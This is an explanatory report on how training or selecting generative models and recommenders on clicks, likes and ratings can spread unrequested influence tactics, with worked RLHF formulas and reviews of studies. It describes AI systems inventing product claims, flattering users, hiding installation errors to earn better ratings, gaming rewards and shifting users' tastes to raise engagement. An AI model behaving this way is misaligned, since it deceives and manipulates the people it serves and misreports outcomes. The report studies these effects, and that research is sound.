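# Influence tactics that generative models learn from engagement signals without being asked

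## What counts as a persuasion tactic that nobody asked for?

Generative models write sales copy, social media posts and chat replies, and people respond by clicking, liking, buying or leaving. Companies record those responses and can use them to train the model or to decide which version of it to keep. This usually makes the model better at getting the responses the company wants. It may also change the model's methods in ways that nobody at the company specified.

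*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) includes a small example from a Stanford experiment in which a language model wrote a sales pitch for a protective Garmin watch case. Before training, the pitch made no claim about the material. After training on the choices and comments of simulated buyers (other language models playing customers), the model described the case as "soft and flexible silicone". The product description did not mention silicone, and the model had been instructed to stay true to it. The case may well be silicone, but the claim is still a fabrication because nothing the model was given supported it.

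### Engagement signals and how they reach a model

An engagement signal is a recorded user action that somebody treats as a sign of success, such as a click, a like, a rating, a reply, a return visit or a purchase. Advertisers often use the click-through rate, which is the number of clicks divided by the number of times an item appeared. An advert shown 1,000 times and clicked 20 times has a rate of 2%. A conversion is the action the seller ultimately wants, usually a purchase or a sign-up. These records don't include the reason the user acted, so a thumbs-up for a correct answer looks the same in the log as a thumbs-up for a compliment.

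The most direct way to use a signal is to train on it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual loop. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes higher-rated responses more likely. The ratings can come from users or from a reward model, a second model that predicts what users would have preferred. El and Zou used a simpler method. They generated two pitches for each product, kept the one that most simulated buyers preferred, and trained the model to reproduce it.

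A company can also filter a model's outputs without changing the model. The model writes several drafts, and a scorer picks the one that the reader sees. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a version from persuasion research in which one trained model judges another model's drafts. Through this selection, a tactic that is rare among the drafts can become common in what people read.

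Finally, companies use A/B tests to choose between finished versions of a model. They split users at random, give one group the current version (A) and the other a candidate (B), and compare the signals. Because users are assigned at random, a gap too large to be chance must come from the versions themselves. Marketers have long found their best slogans this way. Jones and Bergen (2024) argue in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* that click-through rates and similar feedback could improve persuasive models just as efficiently.

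OpenAI runs A/B tests on a small number of ChatGPT users before a launch and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. No training happens during a test, but a long series of tests can act like training, because each winner becomes the starting point for the next candidate. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) raises the possibility that repeated retraining and adjustment could similarly push a recommender system towards whatever raises long-term profit, even if each model optimises only short-term metrics. A/B tests also miss whatever the company does not measure. One ChatGPT update did well in its A/B tests in April 2025, but OpenAI later conceded that the tests had lacked the signals to show how flattering the model had become.

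### The known tactics

An influence tactic is any recognisable way of changing what someone believes or does, fair or unfair. The best-known list, by the social psychologist Robert Cialdini, has six principles: reciprocity, scarcity, authority, liking, social proof and consistency. Work on language models adds emotional appeals, deception and coercion.

Researchers disagree about which of these tactics are acceptable. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) labels 31 of its 42 tactics "aligned" and the other 11 "misaligned". *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) ranks families of tactics by their risk of harming a person's decision-making. Neither paper uses Cialdini's headings throughout, so the matches below are approximate.

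| Tactic | Example | Wei and colleagues | El-Sayed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | "Here is a free guide. Would you leave us a review?" | Aligned | Not listed |
| Scarcity | "Only two left at this price." | Aligned | Not listed |
| Authority | "Cardiologists recommend this monitor." | Aligned | Higher risk if the expertise is fake |
| Liking | "You clearly have an eye for design." | Aligned | Intermediate risk |
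| Social proof | "Most of your neighbours have switched." | Aligned, assuming it is accurate | Higher risk, as conformity pressure |
| Consistency | "You signed our safety pledge, so here is the next step." | Aligned | Not listed |
| Emotional appeal | "Picture the fire starting while they sleep." | Aligned, even with fear or guilt | Higher risk if it stirs negative emotions |
| Deception | "Independently tested" (of an untested product) | Misaligned | Higher risk |
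| Coercion | "Upgrade today or lose your photos." | Misaligned | Higher risk, as threats |

Both groups accept evidence and sound argument, and both object to lies and threats. Most of what advertisers do falls between these. Wei and colleagues count both time pressure and priming as aligned, even though they define priming as often unconscious. A reported rise in "misaligned" tactics therefore depends on which tactics that study lists as misaligned.

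Much of the disagreement over Cialdini's principles goes away once the facts are known. For example, telling a buyer that only two items are left is useful information if it is true. But knowing whether a claim is true is not always enough to decide whether it is manipulative. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about recent crashes, all of them real. They also point to graphic warnings about smoking, which add no new information but do not seem clearly manipulative.

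Strictly, "coercion" means leaving a person only one acceptable option, and a chat model rarely has that power. Wei and colleagues use the word more broadly. Their category of "belief coercion" includes a model telling a juror what probability of guilt to hold, which many readers would call pushy rather than coercive.

### Persuasion and manipulation

El-Sayed and colleagues treat persuasion as influence that a person could, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, which plants a false belief, is one kind of manipulation. These definitions concern a model's output and its likely effect, so they can be applied without deciding whether the model intends anything.

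On this view, manipulation does some harm as a process, whatever its outcome. Rational persuasion can still lead to harm, as when a parent follows good advice about a nutritious meal and serves it to a child with an unknown allergy. People also mix the two in real conversations. A fitness coach may cite solid research on exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice, and Jones and Bergen see no clear line in many cases, such as when someone selects only the true facts that help their side.

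Carroll and colleagues ask the narrower question of when an AI system manipulates people without its designers intending it. They find that definitions of manipulation rely on four criteria (incentive, intent, covertness and harm), and that each has problems.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. One can look for this incentive by checking whether the causal path from the system's output to its reward runs through the user's beliefs, moods or habits. A system with this incentive may still lack the data or capacity to act on it. A model can also produce manipulative text without the incentive, by imitating its training data.

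Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, whether or not it has a mind. Without intent, the definition would include accidents, such as a harmful message that a system tries once at random. But researchers have no agreed way of measuring intent, and the proposed methods tend to require access to the system's internal representation of the world, which is hard to get at in a language model.

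Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, because they class influence that a person notices as persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if not. It remains unclear what the person has to be unaware of. It could be the system's method, how its developers trained it, or the fact that a system is involved at all.

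Deciding whether influence harmed someone requires comparing how they fared with how they would have fared otherwise. For a recommender system, the alternative might be a chronological feed, a competitor's product or no platform, and choosing among them involves value judgements. Some influence that bypasses reflection may also do good, such as a default on an organ-donor form that raises registrations.

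Incentive is the easiest of these criteria to examine from outside the model, because the people who built it can see at least part of the training set-up. Intent is the hardest to examine, which is a good reason to leave it out of any working test for unrequested tactics.

European law does not depend on intent either. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban can apply even when the provider never intended the distortion. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines, which *Prohibited AI practices* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) notes are non-binding, allow emotional advertising that is transparent and accurate. An invented silicone watch case would be unlikely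 to meet the threshold of significant harm.

### A test for "unrequested"

A tactic is unrequested if it meets three conditions:

1. No instruction to the model and no rule in the reward names the tactic.
2. Nobody chose the training examples because they contained it.
3. The model uses it more often than the reference model does, meaning the same model before the optimisation.

Jones and Bergen list three reasons why a model might appear persuasive or deceptive: its training data contained examples, training directly rewarded the behaviour, or it was prompted to behave that way. The test excludes cases in which somebody directed the model towards a particular tactic, leaving only what optimisation added.

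Rewarding a model for sales does not count as requesting a tactic, because the reward specifies only the outcome. Vague instructions are harder to classify. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on ChatGPT's flattery, notes that qualities such as trying to be supportive can have unintended side effects. If a developer asks for a supportive model and gets a flattering one, the flattery was arguably partly requested, so the case seems borderline.

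The condition on training examples depends on why an example is in the set. El and Zou trained on the pitches that won buyers' votes, so any tactic that helped a pitch win ended up in the training data without anyone looking for it. A fair comparison of how often two models use a tactic needs the same prompts for both and a large number of outputs, because a model's writing varies from one run to the next. A single pitch that mentions silicone proves little, but a higher rate of invented details across a thousand products would be evidence.

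A tactic can pass the test without being bad. Wei and colleagues found that both logical appeals and false information were associated with larger shifts in a simulated juror's belief. Few people would object if a model rewarded for such shifts learned to argue more logically, even though that tactic would also be unrequested.

Wei and colleagues told a model to act as a prosecutor, to make conviction as likely as possible using a fixed set of evidence, and to be honest about what it presented. These instructions called for one-sided argument but ruled out inventing evidence, which became far more common once the team rewarded the model for moving the juror's belief. Fabrication therefore passes the test here, while persuasion itself does not. If the researchers had only prompted the model and not trained it, no tactic would have passed, because the model would have been no different from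 the reference model.

If a company trains a model on old adverts and it starts writing "only two left", the tactic does not count as unrequested, because the company chose those adverts for the way they sell, and false urgency came with them. Tactics that a model absorbed from the web during its original training do not count either, because the reference model already has them. "Unrequested" is therefore narrower than "unintended", because Carroll and colleagues treat imitation as one of the main ways a system could learn to manipulate without its designers intending it. If the company then trained its advert-copying model on clicks and the false urgency increased, that increase could count as unrequested, with the model before click training as the reference.

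A model that copies persuasion from its training examples can also use it on topics those examples didn't cover. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, trained a small open model on persuasive arguments about harmless topics, after removing the deliberately deceptive ones. In conversations with no instruction to persuade, the model's rate of persuasion attempts then rose from 59% to 72% on harmless matters of opinion, and from 23% to 59% on conspiracy claims. Nobody wanted the increase on conspiracy claims, but the team had picked the examples because they were persuasive and used no engagement signal, so this is a related but separate problem.

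Flattery that grows after training on likes comes closest to meeting the definition in full. The ChatGPT update of April 2025 added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, and OpenAI found the new version noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it praised and validated users beyond what the facts or their interests warranted. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged this. The evidence is weaker on how often the flattery occurred and what caused it. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process and did not report rates from before and after the update. The update also combined several changes, including some to the model's memory of users, and OpenAI said only that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. Showing that the ratings caused the flattery would require comparing two models that differ only in that signal.

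## How can a click or a like teach a model a tactic?

Training on clicks can make a tactic more common if text that uses it scores even slightly better than text that does not, although a click contains no instructions about how to write. For an idealised model, a short formula gives the size of the increase.

### From clicks to scores

Suppose a shop uses a language model to write adverts and logs which ones people click. To train the model on that log, its developers first turn the log into comparisons. For each prompt (the product details and instructions given to the model), they take two adverts and mark the one with the higher click-through rate as the winner. It helps if the two are otherwise alike, so in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues at Meta paired ads that differed only in their text. For a chatbot,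 the pair could be two replies to the same question, with the user's choice as the winner.

The developers then fit a reward model to these pairs, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every output has a score, and that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as follows:

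P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two outputs for that prompt, r(x, y) is the reward, or score, of output y, and exp is the exponential function. Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time. An output that leads by one point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points wins 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to give the actual wins in the data the highest possible probability.

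If adverts with phrases like "ends tonight" won more of their comparisons, the fitted reward model will give higher scores to similar text, including text that was not in its training data. Nobody has to define false urgency for this to happen.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Developers then use the reward model's scores to train the language model, so that high-scoring adverts become more likely. Left unchecked, this tends to produce strange text, because the reward model's scores are unreliable for writing unlike anything in its training data. Developers therefore add a KL penalty (short for Kullback-Leibler divergence), which charges the model for moving away from the reference model. The full objective is:

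maximise E(r(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The symbol π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to output y for prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the reference model's probability for the same output. E is the average over the prompts and the outputs that the model in training writes for them. The number β is positive and sets the price of moving away, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. For a given prompt, the divergence is:

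KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where Σ adds up over all possible outputs y. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they separate.

This objective has a known solution:

π_new(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all outputs y, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. In terms of π_new, the objective for each prompt is β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_new). Training cannot change the first term, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π_new and positive otherwise, so π_new maximizes the objective.

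In theory, training multiplies the probability of each output by a factor that depends on its score. Real training only approximates this, but Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the standard algorithm comes close if it runs for long enough on a sufficiently flexible model. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this loop when people supply the preferences. Rafailov and colleagues' method skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, but it has the same effect because it optimises the same objective.

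### How 5% becomes 28%, or 89%

*The Time is Ticking* (2023), an online shopping study, describes a common form of false urgency in which a deal has a countdown timer but continues after the timer reaches zero. Suppose the reference model puts something like this in 5% of its adverts, and the reward model scores those adverts 1 point higher than the others. Only the gap matters, so we can set the score of the ordinary adverts to 0.

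With β = 0.5, the false-urgency adverts get a weight of 0.05 × exp(1/0.5) = 0.05 × 7.39 = 0.369. The ordinary adverts keep their weight of 0.95, since exp(0) = 1. The false-urgency adverts' new share is 0.369 / (0.369 + 0.95), or 28%. With β = 0.2, the multiplier is exp(5) = 148.4, so their weight is 7.42 and their share is 7.42 / (7.42 + 0.95), or 89%.

| β | Multiplier, exp(1/β) | Share of adverts with false urgency |
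|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 28% |
| 0.2 | 148.4 | 89% |

A lead of one point means winning 73% of comparisons, so a preference that readers hold only moderately can end up in almost every advert. (The values of β are illustrative. Reward models use different scales, so the same β can be strict for one and lax for another.)

The KL penalty slows this down without preventing it. At β = 0.5, raising the share from 5% to 28% adds 0.23 points to the average reward and incurs a penalty of about 0.14 points, so training still favors the change. The penalty applies equally whether the new text is clearer or more deceptive. It also restrains movement only from the current reference model. If the company adopts the trained model as its new reference and trains again with the same β and the same reward gap, the share rises from 28% to 74%, and a third round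 takes it above 95%.

Picking the highest-scoring of several drafts has a similar effect without any training. If 5% of advert drafts use false urgency and these always outscore ordinary ones, the reader sees false urgency whenever at least one of n drafts contains it. The probability of this is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 30% for seven drafts and 89% for 43. In practice the increase is smaller, because an advert's score also depends on its other qualities and ordinary adverts sometimes score higher.

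Developers often estimate how far this kind of selection moves a model with the formula log(n) − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the true divergence can be very different. With seven drafts in the example above, the formula gives 1.09, but the exact value is 0.33 if ties are broken at random. A single divergence figure is therefore a poor guide to how much more common one tactic has become.

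### The conditions for a tactic to spread

Shapira and colleagues derive an exact expression for the change in any behaviour that an output either has or lacks. In the notation used here:

change in share = p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

where p is the behaviour's share in the reference model's outputs, m₁ is the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) among outputs that have it, and m₀ is the same average among outputs that lack it. For the adverts at β = 0.5, this gives 0.05 × 0.95 × (7.39 − 1) / 1.32 = 0.23, which is the rise from 5% to 28%.

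The tactic must already occur in the model's samples. If p starts at zero, it stays there, and a very small p remains small. A trick that appears in one advert out of 10,000 would reach only about 1.5% at β = 0.2. Familiar sales tactics already appear often enough, since language models are trained on a great deal of advertising.

The signal must also be higher when the tactic is present, so that m₁ is larger than m₀. The tactic does not have to be the reason people clicked. If the adverts with false urgency also happened to have snappier headlines, which drew the clicks, the reward model could learn to reward the urgency too. Training would then make false urgency more common without any benefit.

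Finally, a tactic grows only if nothing else in the reward cancels its advantage. Jiang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for length because their model tended to write overlong adverts. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that would stop a behaviour from growing, β · log(m₁/m₀). In the example it comes to exactly 1 point per false-urgency advert. Applying this penalty requires somebody to have anticipated the tactic. It also requires a reliable detector, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

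These conditions apply to each prompt separately, so when a prompt includes information about the user, a tactic can become more common in responses to some people and not to others.

None of this requires the model to have a plan or any understanding of the reader. But the period over which developers add up the reward affects which tactics the model can learn. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender cannot get a user addicted in a single step, but one that optimises over many steps could change the user gradually. A model rewarded for each advert separately can learn a phrase that gets clicks, but to learn a strategy that works only after several conversations, it would need a reward that counts all of them.

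### What the signal leaves out

A company that trains on clicks usually wants something more than clicks, such as customers who are glad they bought. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without serving the purpose behind it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it. The paper describes training as reducing a complicated human goal to a single score, so very different behaviours can get the same score. For example, a valid proof and an invented one may score equally if the scorer cannot tell them apart.

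Training on engagement signals can go wrong in two ways. First, the reward model may be wrong about what people click. Jiang and colleagues saw this when they trained for too long, and the scores kept improving while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. More click data can help with that. Second, the reward model may be right about clicks, but clicks can be a poor guide to what is good for the customer. More of the same data would then only make the model better at getting clicks.

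Honesty tends to fall into the second gap. A shopper who reads "only two left" cannot see the stockroom. If the claim is equally believable whether or not it is true, it will attract the same clicks, and nothing in those clicks will train the reward model to score the two cases differently. An honest writer can make the claim only when stock is low, so when stock is plentiful, the only way to get the extra reward is to lie.

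In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this for people who see only part of what an AI system does. Their simplest example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. If the user takes a clean screen as a sign of success, a failed installation with a hidden error gets a better rating than one with a visible error. Training on those ratings favours what looks good to the user. They show that, under their assumptions, whenever the resulting behaviour is not truly the best available, it makes results look better than they are ("deceptive inflation"), sacrifices real value to make a good impression ("overjustification"), or both.

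Another problem is that people click or rate a chat before they know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with a shopping chatbot. Only the chatbot could see the table of product features, so customers had to ask about them. Another language model played the customers and supplied the ratings for training. When those ratings came straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the value of the purchases to the customer fell below zero, worse than buying nothing. One trained chatbot told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two products had it, though neither did.

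Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to try two versions of the chatbot. One was trained on immediate ratings, and the other on ratings that the simulated customers gave after learning how the purchase turned out.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once people knew the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
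| Regret rate, from decisions to return the item | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots would have seemed equally good to someone who saw only the immediate ratings. The set-up made lying easy because customers had no other way to check a product. Real shoppers can often read the specifications, which should narrow the gap but may not close it.

NYU Stern's *Only One Left at this Price!* describes a field experiment that found a milder version of the same problem with human-written messages. Researchers randomly assigned the messages to nearly 6,000 customers of a large Asian fashion retailer. Pressure messages such as "Only x products left" sold slightly more than helpful ones such as sizing advice, but they also led to more returns. After subtracting returns, the researchers found that the helpful messages did just as well. A model trained on purchases alone would learn to favour pressure, but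 counting only the purchases customers kept would largely remove that incentive.

### Would honest tactics win anyway?

The same formula also spreads good tactics. If accurate sizing advice gets more clicks than vague praise, training will produce more sizing advice. People dislike being tricked, so a seller whose tricks are obvious may lose the sale. If honest content generally earns more engagement, training on engagement should make models more honest.

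Some of the evidence on urgency supports this. In *Examining the Efficacy of Time Scarcity Marketing Promotions in Online Retail*, Hmurovic, Lamberton and Goldsmith (2023) combined earlier studies with new experiments and found that limited-time offers work in physical shops but may not raise interest online. Lamberton says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Online Shoppers Aren't Falling for Exploding Deals* that the team varied the product and the discount size, but a countdown clock still did not increase purchases. Shoppers given a one-day pizza coupon wondered whether the ingredients were about to expire. With results like these, the one-point advantage in the worked example would be zero or negative, and false urgency would not spread.

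By contrast, Marketing Dive reports average gains of 2.9% from low-stock messages and 1.5% from time limits, based on data from the e-commerce company Qubit covering more than two billion shopping journeys. Qubit had a commercial interest in the subject, and the figures do not separate true claims from false ones. Even in the experiments that cast doubt on these tactics, deadlines worked somewhat better when they came with an outside reason, such as the customer's birthday or Christmas. A model trained on clicks could learn to supply such a reason whether or not it was true.

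Shapira and colleagues come closest to a direct test, though they studied sycophancy rather than urgency. For factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the replies that agreed scored higher on average. The team then generated several drafts with an ordinary chat model and kept the one that scored highest. Choosing from more drafts made the final answer more sycophantic on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic where correction had.

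So the counter-argument is correct for most of those questions but wrong for a large minority. These reward models learned from preference comparisons, not clicks, and the questions had known answers, so the proportions may be quite different for advertising. More generally, the direction of the reward gap predicted the direction of the change.

Punishment for detected lies can count heavily in this process. Suppose a tactic wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten kinds of comparison, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where readers notice the deception. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the losses in that tenth kind outweigh the wins in the other nine, so the tactic's average score is slightly lower than its rivals'.

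Strong optimisation can undo that protection because it favours a tactic's best-scoring examples over its average ones. In a hypothetical case, 19 out of 20 false-urgency adverts are clumsy and score half a point below an ordinary advert, while the twentieth is convincing and scores 3 points above. On average, the tactic scores worse than an ordinary advert, and with weak optimisation (β = 5) its share of adverts slips from 5% to 4.8%. With strong optimisation (β = 0.5), its share rises to 52%, almost all of it the convincing kind. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible. Readers' dislike of lies therefore selects against only the lies they notice.

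An experiment could show which effect is stronger for a given tactic. Researchers would write matched adverts with and without the tactic, include true and false versions of each claim, and show them to people at random. If the false versions get fewer clicks than the plain adverts, the optimistic view is right for that tactic, at least for the kinds of wording tested. If the false and true versions do equally well and both beat the plain advert, training on clicks cannot make the model favour the true one. Scoring the same adverts with the reward model would show whether any advantage comes from real readers or from an error in the scores.

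The researchers would also need to follow the buyers for some weeks to see whether returns cancel the early gains and whether people learn to ignore the tactic. They could then train copies of one model with progressively smaller values of β and count each copy's false claims. A steady fall in false claims would favour the optimistic view, while a fall followed by a rise would suggest that training had first removed the clumsy lies and then taught the model more convincing ones.

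## What did recommender systems show about optimising for engagement?

Social media companies used clicks and likes to rank posts long before anyone trained a language model on such signals. Studies of their recommender systems, which decide what each user sees, are therefore good evidence of what engagement signals favour. But a recommender chooses among content people have already made, so only some of this evidence applies to models that write.

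### Choosing a post and writing one

According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, users of Twitter (now X) write about 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred. The recommender removes illegal material, picks candidate posts and ranks them. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, also describes an AI system that selects and ranks content.

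Ranking by engagement and training on it both make high-scoring content more common, regardless of why it scores highly. Existing posts correspond to the reference model in the previous section's formula. A recommender cannot show a post that nobody has written, just as training cannot increase a tactic that the model never uses.

A generative model has far more to choose from than a recommender, because it can use anything it might write. It can put a compliment, an invented fact and a deadline into one message for one reader, whereas a recommender can spread a false claim only after somebody else has made it.

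Recommenders also choose the author and the topic, whereas a model that writes adverts is usually given the product. A feed may therefore become angrier because its topics have changed rather than because people write about them differently.

### Anger in Twitter's feed

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed for 806 US users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for each person, hiding them while it did so. The team also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed in random order.

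The table gives the difference between the feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings normally vary within the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Twitter's ranking compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
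| Readers' opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers wanted such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers wanted such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments found that its ranking made people spend more time on the platform than a chronological feed did. But users said they preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed to those the ranking selected. The previous section described this gap between engagement and what people value.

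Ranking posts by what people say they want solved only part of the problem. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by users' stated preferences, the feed contained less anger and hostility. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

The audit compared Twitter's whole ranking system with a chronological feed, so it cannot isolate the effect of predicting engagement. The ranking also changed how often particular accounts appeared. In the audit's 2023 preprint, Elon Musk's account appeared 1,236 more times in the ranked feeds than in the chronological ones, and Reuters appeared 518 fewer times. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users generally.

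*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) avoided part of the problem with authors by looking only at posts from accounts that users already followed. The study used a language model to label the values, such as caring or tradition, expressed in the feeds of 715 Americans. People's own values correlated positively (0.30) with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but negatively (−0.15) with the values that X's ranking promoted.

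The weight given to replies may help to explain this. X can weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, and Epstein and colleagues found that people's replies matched their stated values less well than their likes did. People sometimes reply because they object to a post. The team did not test this explanation experimentally, and its data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. If the explanation is right, training a chatbot on replies could teach it to provoke people, while training on likes would more likely teach it to please them.

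### Negative words in headlines

The news site Upworthy ran thousands of experiments in which it showed random groups of visitors different headlines for the same story. People wrote all of these headlines. Editors often had to propose 25 for a story before choosing the most promising to test.

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, covering 53,699 headlines. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by about 1%. These are relative changes, so one negative word would raise the average rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%.

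This advantage is much smaller than the one in the previous section's worked example. If readers chose between two headlines in proportion to these click rates, the one with the extra negative word would win 50.6% of the time, a lead of 0.023 points. The earlier example assumed a lead of one full point for false urgency. With β = 0.2, training would raise the share of headlines with the extra negative word from 5% to about 5.6%, compared with 89% in the earlier example.

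The increase could be larger in practice. If developers pooled clicks from many readers and marked the headline with the higher click rate as the winner, headlines with a small advantage would win more consistently. A model could also use several negative words at once, or combine them with other tactics.

The emotions that attracted clicks differed somewhat from those that Twitter's ranking promoted. Words associated with sadness raised clicks. Moral language and words associated with fear or joy lowered them, and anger words had no clear effect. Robertson and colleagues suggest that clicking is private, whereas sharing shows other people something about you. A model trained on clicks might therefore learn a different tone from one trained on shares.

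The headlines in each experiment were for the same story, so differences in topic cannot explain the results. But the editors did not add negative words at random, so headlines with those words may have differed in other ways the analysis did not capture. Upworthy's headlines also drew fewer clicks as the site aged, which Robertson and colleagues think may mean that readers had got used to its style. A model that kept learning from fresh clicks could switch tactics when that happened.

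### People learn from likes too

Engagement signals also affect what people write, and so what a recommender can recommend. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. They trained a classifier to detect moral outrage, meaning anger or disgust at a perceived wrong combined with blame or a wish to punish. When a user's outraged tweets received twice as many likes and shares as usual, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day.

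The analysis adjusted for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets received. It still could not show that likes caused the outrage, so the team also ran two experiments with 120 people each. In each of 30 rounds on a simulated Twitter, participants chose to post either an outraged or a neutral tweet, trying to collect as many likes as possible. When outrage earned more likes, they chose it more often as the rounds went on. In the second experiment, one group received more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose those.

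So people can learn either style from likes. However, participants in the experiments were told to seek likes, and ordinary users have other reasons for posting. On Twitter, feedback had less effect on people in politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common and users could learn it by watching others.

This makes the effect of ranking harder to measure. If years of likes have already made people's posts angrier, a chronological feed contains some of that anger too. Milli and colleagues note that their comparison could therefore underestimate the long-term effect.

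### Recommenders that change their users

A recommender can raise its score by getting better at predicting what users will click or by making users easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) simulated a news site to see when a system would start to benefit from changing its users.

Each recommender learned only from the accuracy of its immediate predictions. In some runs, the researchers trained 20 of them side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. These recommenders became accurate sooner, but their users' interests also changed faster and further. Some change was inevitable, because the simulation assumed that showing an article always increased interest in its topic. Choosing among recommenders by their results added to this change, even though the measure of success stayed the same.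 Companies do something similar when they pick winners from a long series of A/B tests.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users who gradually adopt tastes that are easier to satisfy. It compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with two that planned ahead, one of which lost reward for changing users' tastes. The table scores how well the items users chose matched their tastes at the time and the tastes they started with.

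| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by leading users to things they would not originally have valued. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement. The researchers had designed the setting so that changing people's tastes would increase engagement.

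### One simulation, step by step

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) shows how such a strategy can develop. The paper's recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It earns one point per click, and its only data are how often it has recommended each source and how often the user clicked.

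One simulated user, the "strong left" one, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Whenever the recommender shows this user something right-wing, the chance of clicking on left-wing articles rises by a random amount on average, up to a limit of 75%. The recommender is not told this. It learns by trial and error which choices lead to the most clicks over the whole session, and settles on a strategy with three stages:

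1. In roughly the first quarter, it shows mostly left-wing and centrist articles, and the user's clicks reveal which side they are on.
2. In the second quarter, it shows mainly right-wing articles, although the user rarely clicks on them.
3. In the second half, it shows mainly left-wing articles, which the user is now more likely to click.

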